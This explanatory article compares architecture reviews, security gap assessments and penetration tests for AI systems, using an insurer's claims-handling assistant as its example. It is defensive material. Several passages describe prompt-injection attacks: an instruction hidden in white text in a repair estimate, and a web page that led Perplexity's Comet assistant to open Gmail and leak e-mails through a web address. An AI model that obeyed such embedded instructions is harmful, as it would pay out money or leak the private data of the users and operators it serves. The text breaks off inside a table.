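# External security review of AI systems: architecture review, security gap assessment and penetration testing compared

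## What a security review of an AI system looks at, and how

In an external security review of an AI system, people from outside the organisation that runs the system check how well the system withstands theft, tampering and misuse. Reviewers sell three main kinds of review. In an architecture review, they study the system's design for weaknesses. In a security gap assessment, they compare the organisation's safeguards, one by one, with a published standard. In a penetration test, they try, with permission and within agreed limits, to break into one running copy of the system.

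To meet the *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, a European standards body, developers must test the security of every model, application and system before releasing it. The standard recommends using independent testers but does not require it. Organisations therefore often decide whether to hire outside reviewers and which review to buy. To decide, they need to know what can be attacked and how a reviewer can check it.

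### What there is to attack

An AI system is a model together with everything around it. Suppose an insurer runs an assistant, built on a large language model, that answers customers' e-mails about their claims. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, learned in training. A thief who copies the file has a working copy of the model, and an intruder who can alter it can change how the assistant treats every customer. Many organisations never hold the weights because they rent the model from a supplier over the internet, so their concern is the access key to the supplier's service.

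If the insurer has trained the model further on old claims letters, those letters are a target too. They can leak, and an attacker who adds material to them can change what the model learns, which is known as data poisoning. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where public training data came from and recommends that they record at least the web address and the time of collection.

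Once the assistant is running, it works from prompts, the text that the model receives as input. The insurer writes a standing system prompt that sets the assistant's task and tone. The software then adds the customer's message and any documents found by a search, such as policy terms or earlier letters. The model can also call tools, such as one that looks up a claim and another that pays it. Each tool acts through a service account, a login for software rather than a person, and that account's rights determine how much damage a misused tool can do. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function. The hosting consists of the servers, containers and cloud settings on which the assistant runs.

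Suppliers and staff procedures are easier to overlook because neither appears on a list of the insurer's servers. Suppliers provide the model, the software libraries and the cloud service, so the insurer's system inherits any flaws in them. Staff procedures set out who may edit the system prompt, how soon someone must cancel a leaver's keys, and who switches the assistant off if it starts sending odd letters overnight. ETSI requires organisations to vet outside providers, train staff in AI security according to their roles, and write, test and maintain an incident plan.

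*How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, from the research institute RAND, groups the trouble spots in a similar way: data and retrieval, tools and code execution, "glue code", access and identity, hosting, and the handling of outputs. Glue code is the ordinary software that passes text between the model, its memory and its tools. RAND says most real-world failures originate there rather than in the model, but it gives no count of incidents, so this is expert judgement. If it is even roughly right, a reviewer who spends the whole budget typing hostile questions into a chat window will miss many of the problems.

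### Five terms

A *security control* is a technical or organisational safeguard. One control at the insurer is the rule that an employee must approve any payment above €500.

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the term to weak procedures and internal controls as well as weak software. The €500 limit is a control, and it has a vulnerability if the payment tool checks each payment against it but never checks the total, because ten payments of €499 would then go through without anyone's approval.

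A *threat model* is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want and what routes they could use. The insurer's might include a claimant who wants a payout he is not owed and can send e-mails with attachments. Threat models become outdated, and ETSI requires organisations to revisit theirs when a new setting or configuration option brings new risks.

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The text of the claimant's attachment crosses one when the software copies it into the model's input. The model's output crosses another when it becomes a command to the payment tool. People overlook this second boundary more easily because both sides belong to the insurer. RAND's list of common failures includes internal tools that trust whatever command a model generates.

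*Prompt injection* is text that a model reads as data but follows as instructions. A user can type it (direct injection), or someone can hide it in a document that the model will later read (indirect injection). For example, the claimant might attach a repair estimate that contains an instruction to approve the claim in full, written in white text on a white background. The attack works because the model receives the insurer's instructions, the customer's e-mail and the attachment as one run of text, with no reliable way to tell which part has authority. ETSI names indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software.

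How much harm an injection does depends mostly on the other parts of the system. If an employee has to approve the payment, the hidden instruction produces a bad draft that the employee may catch. If the service account can pay claims without approval, the money goes out before anyone checks. A reviewer therefore has to know what the account can do and whether payments need approval before saying how serious the injection is.

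### Examine, interview, test

NIST recognises three methods for checking whether a control works: examining, interviewing and testing. Together they cover nearly everything a security reviewer does. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a guide for organisations that hold sensitive US government information, defines examining as reviewing, studying, inspecting or analysing something, and interviewing as discussing it with the people concerned. It defines testing as exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

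The methods apply to four kinds of object: specifications (policies, plans, design documents), mechanisms (the safeguards built into hardware and software), activities (making a backup, rehearsing an incident) and individuals. An AI system has all four, and the scheme applies to it unchanged. For example, a reviewer can read the system prompt as a specification and test an output filter as a mechanism.

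Ross and Pillitteri illustrate the methods with privileged accounts, which have more rights than an ordinary user's account. The assessor has to determine whether the organisation has defined which people or roles may hold privileged accounts, whether it restricts the accounts to them, and whether the holders switch to an ordinary account for ordinary work. For evidence, the assessor can examine the access policy, the list of privileged accounts, the configuration settings and the audit records, interview the system administrators, and test the mechanism that enforces the restriction.

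At the insurer, the assessor might read in the policy that payment rights are reserved for the finance team, then find in the list of accounts that the assistant's service account has them too. An administrator explains in an interview that a colleague widened the account's rights during a pilot project and nobody narrowed them again. The assessor then sends a small payment request from the account, and it goes through. From the policy alone, the assessor would have found no problem. The test alone would have shown that the account could make payments, but not that this broke a rule or how it happened. The cause matters because the same thing may have happened to other accounts.

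For each determination, the assessor records "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" can mean that the assessor found an anomaly that may need attention, or that they did not get enough information to decide, so an organisation should ask how many of these verdicts are of each kind. It should also ask what evidence supports the "satisfied" verdicts, because assessors choose which of the documents, people and mechanisms listed in the guide to assess. Ross and Pillitteri set no minimum number of methods or objects, so two assessors can reach the same verdict, one after reading a policy and the other after testing a mechanism.

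### Depth and coverage

Each method can vary in depth and coverage. Depth is the rigour and detail with which the assessor applies the method, and coverage is the number and types of objects the assessor applies it to. NIST's 2014 manual sets three levels for each, called basic, focused and comprehensive. A revised edition, NIST (2022), has replaced that manual, but NIST's glossary still gives the same three values for coverage and cites the revised edition. For reading documents, NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, a collection of worked procedures, uses "review" for basic depth, "study" for focused and "analyse" for comprehensive.

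| Setting | Depth: reading documents | Depth: testing | Coverage | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Review: a high-level look for required content and obvious errors | No knowledge of the inside ("black box") | A representative sample | The control is in place and free of obvious errors |
| Focused | Study: a closer reading that yields more evidence | Some knowledge, such as the high-level design ("gray box") | The sample, plus particular items that matter most | Also: more reason to believe that the control is set up correctly and works as intended |
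| Comprehensive | Analyse: a thorough check that the document is correct, complete and consistent | Detailed design and source code ("white box") | A sufficiently large sample, plus the particular items | Also: more reason still, and reason to believe that the control keeps working over time |

The breadth and depth of a review can be set independently. A reviewer can read the source code of an assistant's payment tool line by line and look at no other tool, or briefly check the settings of every tool the assistant has. Either review might take a week, and they would find different things.

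A black-box test is the shallowest setting on NIST's scale, and a clean result supports only the weakest of the three conclusions. The test can look more demanding because the testers start with nothing, as a stranger would. But testers who have the source code and design documents can target the places where a fault is likely.

NIST gives no numbers for "representative" or "sufficiently large", and leaves the organisation and its assessors to agree on them. The choice matters because a sample can miss a flaw altogether.

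### How often a sample misses a flaw

A language model usually has some randomness in its output, so the same hidden instruction may fail many times and then work. Suppose that an attack succeeds in a share *p* of trials and that the trials are independent. One trial misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* = 2% on each trial, a team that runs *n* = 50 trials has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of seeing no successes, even though fifty trials produce one success on average. The team could then report that the attack does not work. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% would take about 150 trials.

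The same formula also gives an upper bound on *p* when *n* trials produce no success. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run with no successes would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Fifty trials without a success are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, and three hundred with up to about 1%. Even a 1% rate is a concern if the attacker can keep trying. At that rate, a claimant who sends a hundred such e-mails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

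The same arithmetic applies to coverage. If 2% of a large company's service accounts have excessive rights, a random sample of fifty has about a 36% chance of including none of them.

Both results depend on the trials being independent and resembling real attacks. Fifty rewordings of one malicious e-mail are closer to one trial than to fifty, since a defence that stops the first is likely to stop the rest. The bound also covers only the kind of attack in the sample. Testing with three hundred harmless-looking repair estimates reveals little about an attack through the insurer's search index, and nothing about whether anyone would notice a stolen key.

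### Which review uses which method, and what sellers call it

In an architecture review, the reviewers mainly examine diagrams and design documents and interview the engineers. A gap assessment applies the same two methods to each control and also tests selected mechanisms. A penetration test is nearly all testing. NIST points out that most tests compare a mechanism with a specification written beforehand, whereas a penetration test can reveal properties that no specification mentions.

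The labels used on the market do not follow these distinctions. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) uses "information security assessment" for the whole activity of determining how well something meets its security objectives, with penetration testing as one technique among dozens. NIST's glossary lists "security assessment" as a synonym of "security control assessment" and gives several near-identical definitions, all about whether controls are correctly implemented, work as intended and have the desired effect. It also gives a much looser definition, an evaluation of the security that a system, device or process provides, which would fit any of the three reviews.

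Providers, meanwhile, use the word "assessment" for a single product. Petronella Tech's *NIST 800-171A Assessment Services*, for example, is a check against a fixed list of 110 requirements in 14 families. Ross and Pillitteri's edition of the same NIST document is a different version with 17 families, so customers can't tell from the number in the product's title which version they will get.

An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", defined to cover the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. NIST had been adapting its general catalogue of controls to AI, with attention to components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings. In October it renamed the project, and the page is now titled *SP 800-53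 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Older documents keep the old name, so a customer may see the project under either name.

A buyer therefore has to judge an offer by its scope rather than its title. The scope should state which parts of the system the reviewers will examine, which methods they will use, how deeply they will look, how large a sample they will take, and which edition of which standard they will apply, if any. Two firms can each offer the insurer an "AI security assessment" when one may plan to hold four interviews and read the policies, and the other to spend two weeks attacking a test copy of the assistant.

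## Architecture review: checking the design

An architecture review can start before the system is built, when the design is still easy to change. In OWASP SAMM, a scheme that organisations use to rate their own software security practices, the reviewer checks whether the design meets the organisation's security and compliance requirements and whether it sufficiently reduces the threats the organisation faces. The reviewer considers typical threats at the scheme's lowest maturity level, and threats identified for the particular system at the next level.

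The security firm NCC Group sells a "design review" based on existing documents, an "architecture review" that adds whiteboard sessions with the developers, and threat modelling as an extension. The whiteboard sessions are worth having because developers often know about connections that are missing from the documents.

### What the client hands over

The main document is a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. Its four kinds of element are external entities (people and outside systems), processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. In the insurer's diagram, the claimant is an external entity, the model and the payment tool are processes, and the claims database and search index are data stores. One data flow carries an attachment's text into the model, and another carries a payment request out.

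These diagrams grow quickly. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a small company's system that reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. The system's diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

The reviewer also needs a list of components and their versions, the permissions of every service account, and details of the suppliers, including what data each one receives and keeps. For an AI system, the client should also provide the system prompt and the definition of each tool. Without them, the reviewer can see that the model is connected to a payment tool but not what inputs the tool accepts.

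An architecture review can be short. 7ASecurity's *Super Tanks lightweight threat model* (2026) describes one that took 1.35 working days. It covered open-source software that checks AI agents' actions before they take effect. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. Two senior auditors worked from the documentation and the source code of one fixed version. The firm states that the review was not a penetration test and that nobody validated a running system.

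### From trust boundaries to a list of threats

*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes threat modelling as answering four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. The diagram shows what the team is building. To find what can go wrong, the reviewer draws the trust boundaries on the diagram and examines every flow that crosses one.

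The security firm Trail of Bits started its audit of Comet, Perplexity's AI web browser, with two zones: the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers (*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, 2026). The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history created paths between the two. A list of tools is therefore useful for checking an architecture diagram, which is incomplete if any tool lacks an arrow.

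Many reviewers look for threats with STRIDE, a method from Microsoft named after the initials of six categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or program | Someone writes in another claimant's name |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | An intruder edits the policy terms in the search index |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An employee denies approving a payment, and the log names only the assistant |
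| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | The assistant quotes one customer's medical letter to another |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Thousands of long attachments use up the monthly budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A claimant's e-mail sets off the payment tool |

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, sets out the procedure. The categories of threat that apply depend on the kind of element. An external entity is open to spoofing and repudiation, a data store or data flow is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and a process is open to all six categories. For each pairing of an element with a category, the analyst goes through a checklist of concrete attacks and strikes out those that cannot apply. The e-mail system with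 27 data flows would produce 166 pairings to check, so analysts usually treat similar elements as one.

The analyst uses assumptions, such as "only employees can write to the search index", to rule out attacks. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, point out that such assumptions stay implicit in practice. If the assumption about the index is unstated and wrong, the analyst has dismissed a real threat and nobody has a reason to look at it again. A client should ask for the assumptions in writing and have the engineers check them.

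STRIDE predates language models, but its categories can be adapted to them. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends tampering to include contaminating training data, and elevation of privilege to include jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

### From threats to findings

For each threat, the reviewer looks for a control that would stop or limit it and checks whether that control is at the right point in the design. According to *Threat modeling*, a page from the software architecture project arc42, the lasting product is a record that links every ranked threat to a decision, an owner for that decision, and evidence.

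A review of the insurer's design might find that the assistant's service account can pay claims, and that the only safeguard is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to wait for approval. A claimant could therefore trigger a payment by hiding an instruction in an attachment. The reviewers might rate the severity as high and recommend that the payment tool itself block any request above €500 that lacks an employee's approval.

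This remedy works however the attacker words the instruction, whereas a filter built to catch one malicious e-mail may miss the next. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the main reason to look for design flaws is that fixing one removes a whole class of vulnerabilities. But the remedy would still let ten payments of €499 through, so the reviewer has to check each fix against the list of threats.

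### Questions peculiar to AI

The reviewer first traces every piece of untrusted text that can reach the model. This text can come from customers' messages, search results, tool outputs, stored memories and other agents. *Every Component Passed Review*, a set of slides from the 2026 security conference TROOPERS, recommends giving no trust to instructions found in the model's input. It treats memory as uncertain because text from an earlier session can return as input to a later one. At the insurer, an instruction hidden in a letter that the assistant summarised in March could take effect in June, when the assistant opens the customer's file again.

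The reviewer next asks what the model could read or do if it followed such an instruction. The answer depends on all its tools together, including any agents it can ask for help. If the e-mail assistant cannot pay claims but can pass requests to a finance agent that can, it can in effect pay claims. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names memory, tool authorisation and delegation between agents as design choices that can contain weaknesses or amplify them.

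A restriction written only in the system prompt depends on the model following it, so the reviewer needs to know which restrictions other software enforces. To find out, the reviewer can assume that an attacker controls the model's output and check which restrictions still hold. A spending limit inside the payment tool would hold, as would a limit on the account's access to only the current customer's file, but a prompt instruction such as "Never reveal other customers' data" would not.

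The reviewer also looks for any component that can both access private data and send data out. The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The security company Penligent summarises his point as being that an attacker can often trick such a system into stealing from its own operator. Snyk, another security company, gives the example of an agent that investigates failed software builds, using one tool to read sensitive build logs and another to post public comments. Each tool may look harmless on its own, so a reviewer who approved them one at a time could miss that together they can expose the logs.

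Any system that can open an arbitrary web address can leak data by including it in the address, even if the system has no e-mail tool. In one of the attacks on Comet, a web page contained instructions for the assistant to collect several "fragments" before summarising the page. The first fragment redirected the assistant to the user's Gmail. The assistant then opened a web address that contained the text it had collected, which sent the e-mails to the attackers' server.

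### A flaw that only a redesign removes

Suppose the same model reads the claimant's repair estimate and decides whether to call the payment tool. The insurer could reword the system prompt, train the model to resist injections, or add a filter for suspicious text, but an outsider's text would still reach a model that can make payments. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes all three defences as heuristics that make attacks harder but don't guarantee protection.

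"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" proposes the stricter rule that once a model has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. It describes six agent designs that follow this rule to varying degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice through the user's request, but only among listed actions |
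| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for that one document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
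| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the data | Change the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, which still depends on the message |

In the dual-LLM pattern, the planning model handles untrusted text only as a named placeholder. Ordinary software inserts the real text when it calls a tool.

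The insurer could combine these ideas. A model without tools would read the estimate and return an amount and a date. Ordinary code would reject anything else and then apply the payment rules. A hidden order to approve the claim in full would no longer have any effect. The estimate could still state a false amount, but it would face the same checks as any other forged estimate.

A reviewer should check more than which design pattern a system follows, because a system can follow a pattern and still be open to attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file-sorting assistant that commits in advance to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An instruction hidden in a file could still get it to move sensitive documents to a public network drive. They also describe an e-mail assistant with a fixed plan, which cannot add a new action. A message it is answering could still make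 it hide private data in the reply as invisible characters.

The patterns also make a system less useful. For example, a model that answers questions from a database can't judge whether its query results answer the question if it never sees them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their conclusions on reasoning through ten example applications rather than counting blocked attacks. Their guarantees therefore hold only if the developers build the system as designed.

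### How complete and repeatable threat modelling is

The classic measurement of STRIDE is a study by Scandariato and colleagues, published in 2015. Over three years, 57 master's students in teams analysed a digital publishing system. In the first two years, 81% of the threats the average team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of the threats that applied. In the third year, when the system had login and access controls, the figures were 76% and 31%.

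The results also varied widely between teams. Three teams analysed the same part of the system, used by readers and advertisers, and found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats. Teams that spent more time did not find more, and the researchers had the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed. Experienced reviewers might do better. The researchers counted missed threats against a checklist, so a recall of 36% does not mean that the teams missed 64% of the dangerous flaws.

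The choice of method affects which threats people find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared a technique that considers risk from the start with one that leaves it to the end. Participants using the first technique found twice as many high-priority threats, while those using the second found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The number of threats found is therefore poor evidence of a review's quality.

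Methods made for AI also have gaps. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three of them to the e-mail system and compared the results with OWASP's list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. Two methods identified threats in four of the nine categories that applied, and the third did so in only three, missing prompt injection. None identified supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it should have), leaks of the system prompt, or misinformation. The comparison covered only one system and depended on the researchers' judgment about which threats matched which category. Even so, the gaps include some of the most important questions about an agent's design, so a reviewer who uses such a method should ask those questions separately.

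Language models can now do part of an architecture review. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested tools on two applications deliberately built with 70 known flaws. Microsoft's STRIDE-based threat modelling tool covered 39 and missed all 10 flaws in an AI customer-support feature. The researchers' own tool, which uses GPT-5, covered 65 in its best configuration.

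Its results depended on the documents it received. On the larger application, which had 63 flaws, it covered 46 when given only the data-flow diagram, 54 with some project documentation and 52 with more. The last two runs together covered 58 because each found flaws that the other missed, which is a reason to run such a tool more than once. However, the scoring was generous. It counted a threat that described either a flaw or only a condition that made the flaw exploitable, and it did not penalize irrelevant threats.

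*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) reported less favourable results. It compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two applications that use biometric login. The tools performed poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had found. Part of the difference may come from how the tools were scored, since matching an expert's list is a different task from covering planted flaws. Newer models have also replaced the ones in both studies, so the scores probably understate what current tools can do.

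Human threat lists are not a perfect standard either. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, and the models also produced plausible threats that were not on the list. It is sensible to use these tools for a second review, with a human reviewer checking any threats they add.

### Where the documents and the running system differ

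Even a perfect analysis of a diagram applies only to the system as drawn, and the code may differ. *Checking Security Compliance between Models and Code* (2021) uses three terms to compare a design with its code. Convergence means that the two match. An absence is something in the design that the code lacks, such as an approval check that appears in the insurer's diagram but that nobody programmed. A divergence is a data flow in the code that the design lacks, such as one that sends every prompt to an undocumented outside logging service.

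Finding such differences takes work. The researchers first had to draw diagrams of five Java projects from the documentation and the code. The study's software then suggested matches between diagram elements and pieces of code. On its first pass, it found 70% of the correct matches, and about half of its suggestions were right. After a few rounds of human correction, the figures rose to 92% and 87%.

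Comparing the design with the code doesn't check the settings of the running system. The insurer's diagram may show a search index that holds only policy terms, while in production someone has set it to index customers' attachments too. The reviewer would then wrongly treat everything in the index as trusted.

A coding error can also defeat a sound design. For example, the payment tool might store its €500 limit in cents, as 50,000, but receive payments in euros. The diagram would correctly show a check, but that check would let through a payment of €40,000.

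Some controls are documented but not carried out. A policy may require staff to replace access keys every 90 days, and the engineers may sincerely say in interviews that they do, although nobody has replaced one for two years. The reviewer needs the keys' creation dates to discover this.

A good report therefore includes the evidence for each control, which may be someone's description, the reviewer's inspection of the code or exported settings, or an observation of the control working. 7ASecurity reports that it saw several controls in Super Tanks and made limited checks of the source code. It also mentions 1,398 automated tests "reported as passing". This is better evidence than a diagram alone, but it applies to one version of the code, and someone who installs the software could still configure it badly.

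### Deriving test cases from the design

Penetration testers can use an architecture review to decide where to look. NCC Group offers the results of its reviews as a blueprint for later testing, and Trail of Bits used its model of Comet's data paths to develop attacks that stole e-mails from Gmail.

*Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture* (Jafari, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate this step. Its test cases include a weakness, an entry point, a target and the connection between them, but no particular tool or exploit. In one example, a technician is allowed to read a machine's logs only after the machine has failed. The test case is based on the possibility that the software might check the technician's role but not the state of the machine. A tester would therefore try to read the logs while the machine is running normally.

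The researchers gave two language models the designs of three systems and asked for test cases covering five weaknesses, which made 15 cases for each combination of model and prompting method. The best combination, Gemini 3 Pro with one worked example in the prompt, produced 13 correct cases and 14 useful ones. With several examples, the same model produced 6 correct cases and 10 useful ones. Some of the faulty cases referred to components that did not exist, and others named the wrong kind of harm.

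All five weaknesses concerned authorisation and access control, so the scores provide little evidence about prompt injection or poisoned data. Practitioners involved in the study judged the cases, partly with the help of GPT-5.2, one of the two models under evaluation. The scores are not based on running the tests on a working system. Before using such a case, a tester should confirm that the components it names exist and are connected.

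## Security gap assessment: checking controls against a standard

Many security controls, such as backups, staff training and the return of laptops, do not appear on a data-flow diagram, so an architecture review may miss them. A gap assessment covers them if they are in the baseline, the published list of controls that the assessor works through. An organisation can do the assessment itself or hire outsiders, and NIST (2021) offers its procedures for both.

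### From a standard to a list of gaps

The insurer and the assessor first agree on a baseline and the systems to compare with it. They then tailor the baseline by removing controls that cannot apply, filling in values that the standard leaves open, and adding controls for risks that it omits. For example, an insurer that only rents its model can remove the controls on storing weights.

Tailoring the controls can decide the assessment's result in advance. Many controls have a blank to fill in, such as how soon staff must cancel a leaver's access. If the insurer fills in 30 days, it can pass while a dismissed engineer keeps access for four weeks. A removed control never appears as a gap. ETSI allows a system's operator to consider a control's cost, which is reasonable but makes expensive controls easy to drop. The assessment report should therefore list every removed control with the reason.

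The requirements also depend on the organisation's role. Under ETSI's definitions, anyone who creates or adapts a model is a developer, and anyone who runs one within their own infrastructure is a system operator. The insurer becomes both when it trains a model further on its claims letters, so it must also meet the requirements for developers, such as keeping a separate environment for training.

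Next, the assessor turns each control into statements that are either true or false. NIST publishes such statements for its own controls. According to the 2014 edition of its manual, NIST broke the controls into small parts so that assessors can point to the exact part that fails and software can check different parts at different intervals. For instance, if a control requires staff to review the list of accounts every month and delete the unused ones, they may be reviewing the list but not deleting the unused accounts.

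The assessor gathers evidence for each statement by examining, interviewing or testing, then marks the statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Each statement marked "other than satisfied" goes on a list of gaps, with the risk, a remedy, an owner and a date. US federal agencies call this list a plan of action and milestones. It helps to specify what evidence is needed to close each gap, because otherwise the owner may close it by only writing a policy.

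### One control from start to finish

Suppose the insurer has taken a model whose weights are public and trained it on old claims letters. The new weights may reveal customers' details, so the insurer keeps them encrypted in cloud storage. Forty engineers and contractors can open the storage with personal logins. A program that retrains the model every month uses an access key, a long string that works like a password. Six engineers have copied this key to their own machines so they can step in when the program fails.

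A control in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, requires an organisation to disable a leaver's access within a time limit it sets itself, and to revoke the credentials associated with that person. The insurer sets the limit at 24 hours. The assessor points out that the program's key belongs to no particular person, so the control, read literally, would not cover it. The insurer and the assessor agree to treat any key a leaver could have copied as one of the leaver's credentials, and to add a statement about copies of the weights.

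| Statement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer has set a time limit for ending a leaver's access | The access policy | Satisfied: 24 hours |
| Staff disabled every leaver's login within the limit | A list of the past year's leavers and the login system's log | Other than satisfied: 11 of 12 were on time |
| Staff replaced every shared key that a leaver could have copied | The key's creation date, interviews with engineers, a trial of the key | Other than satisfied: the key is older than three of the departures and still works |
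| No leaver kept a copy of the weights | Download logs and returned laptops | Other than satisfied: the logs go back only 30 days, so the assessor cannot tell |

The personnel department's list had only 11 names. The assessor found the twelfth leaver, a contractor, by looking through payments to staffing agencies. Administrators disable a login when they get a notice from the personnel system, which does not include contractors. The contractor's login stayed open for nine days, until a colleague noticed it.

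The assessor learned of the shared key only in an interview, after asking an engineer what happens if the retraining program fails at night. With the insurer's permission, an administrator then tried the key from a computer outside the office, and it opened the storage. Three former employees may therefore still be able to download the model.

The list of gaps has three entries. For the first, the head of machine learning must replace the shared key the same day and, within 60 days, move the program to credentials that expire after an hour. This gap is closed once the old key no longer works and the settings show the expiry time. For the second, the personnel and purchasing departments have a month to start sending departure notices for contractors. For the third, the cloud team must keep download logs for a year. The insurer should also start an incident investigation, without waiting for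 the report, to find out whether a former employee has already used the key.

### Existence, correctness and operation over time

When people say a control is "in place", they may mean that it exists, that it is set up correctly, or that it has worked over a period, and they often don't say which.

An alarm might warn the security team when someone downloads an unusual amount of data from the weights store. The assessor can confirm that it exists by finding the rule in the monitoring software. The alarm may still be useless, because it only goes off at 100 gigabytes and the weights take up 60, or because it sends its warnings to the mailbox of someone who has left. To check for these faults, the assessor needs the settings and preferably a trial download.

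A successful trial shows only that the alarm works that day. To find out whether it worked over the past six months, the assessor needs dated records from the whole period: the downloads, the warnings, what the team did about each warning, and any changes to the rule. For example, someone might have switched the alarm off in March during a migration that triggered too many warnings, then switched it back on in May.

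Some controls are not needed during the period under review. If nobody had left the insurer that year, the records could not show whether staff disable leavers' logins on time, and the assessor should report that instead of marking the control "satisfied". For rare events, the assessor has to rely on rehearsals, because the record of a tested incident or recovery plan is the closest most organisations will have to evidence of operation.

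Accountants issue two types of SOC 2 report on a service provider's controls. A Type 1 report describes the controls and their design on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. Gap assessments have no such labels, so the client has to put the period in the scope statement.

Evidence about AI systems goes out of date faster because their owners keep retraining and replacing the models. ETSI (2026) argues that point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient for such systems, and has published a method for automated, continuous assessment. Automation works well for controls that leave a trace in settings or logs, such as the age of a key, but it can't establish whether the engineer on duty knows how to switch the assistant off. ETSI's baseline also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests, so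 readers should rely less on a report from before the update.

### How many items to check

Large organisations have too many accounts, changes and approvals for an assessor to inspect them all by hand, so the assessor takes a sample. If 5% of accounts are wrongly configured, the probability that a random sample of 25 includes none of them is 0.95^25, or about 28%. The assessor would need to sample 59 accounts to bring that probability below 5%.

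If one account in a sample of 25 is wrong, the error rate in the sample is 4%, but by the 95% convention used earlier, the result is compatible with up to about 18% of all accounts being wrong. The assessor should ask for a larger sample, or find out why the account was wrong and look for others with the same cause.

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. Five percent of the insurer's forty logins is two, and a sample of 25 would miss both with a probability of only (15/40) × (14/39), about 13%. But there is no reason to sample so few logins, because a short program can compare all forty with the list of current staff. Sampling is worth its risk when a person has to read each item, as with written approvals for changes to the system prompt.

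A sample of any size will miss people who are not on the list it is drawn from. If the assessor had drawn names only from the personnel department's list, the sample could not have included the contractor. It is safer to check both from people to accounts, to find leavers who still have access, and from accounts and keys to people, to find keys without an owner.

### Baselines for AI in late 2026

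SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, apply to organisations of any kind. Independent bodies certify organisations against ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI. Other baselines cover AI in more technical detail. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes one published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for protecting model weights.

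| Baseline | State in late 2026 | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Revision 5, in use | Security and privacy controls for any information system | Detailed guidance on AI |
| NIST's overlays for AI | In preparation, with final versions planned for 2027 | Adaptations of SP 800-53 controls for five uses of AI | Ordinary controls, which NIST assumes are already there |
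| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2022 edition, open to certification | How an organisation manages information security | Attacks specific to AI |
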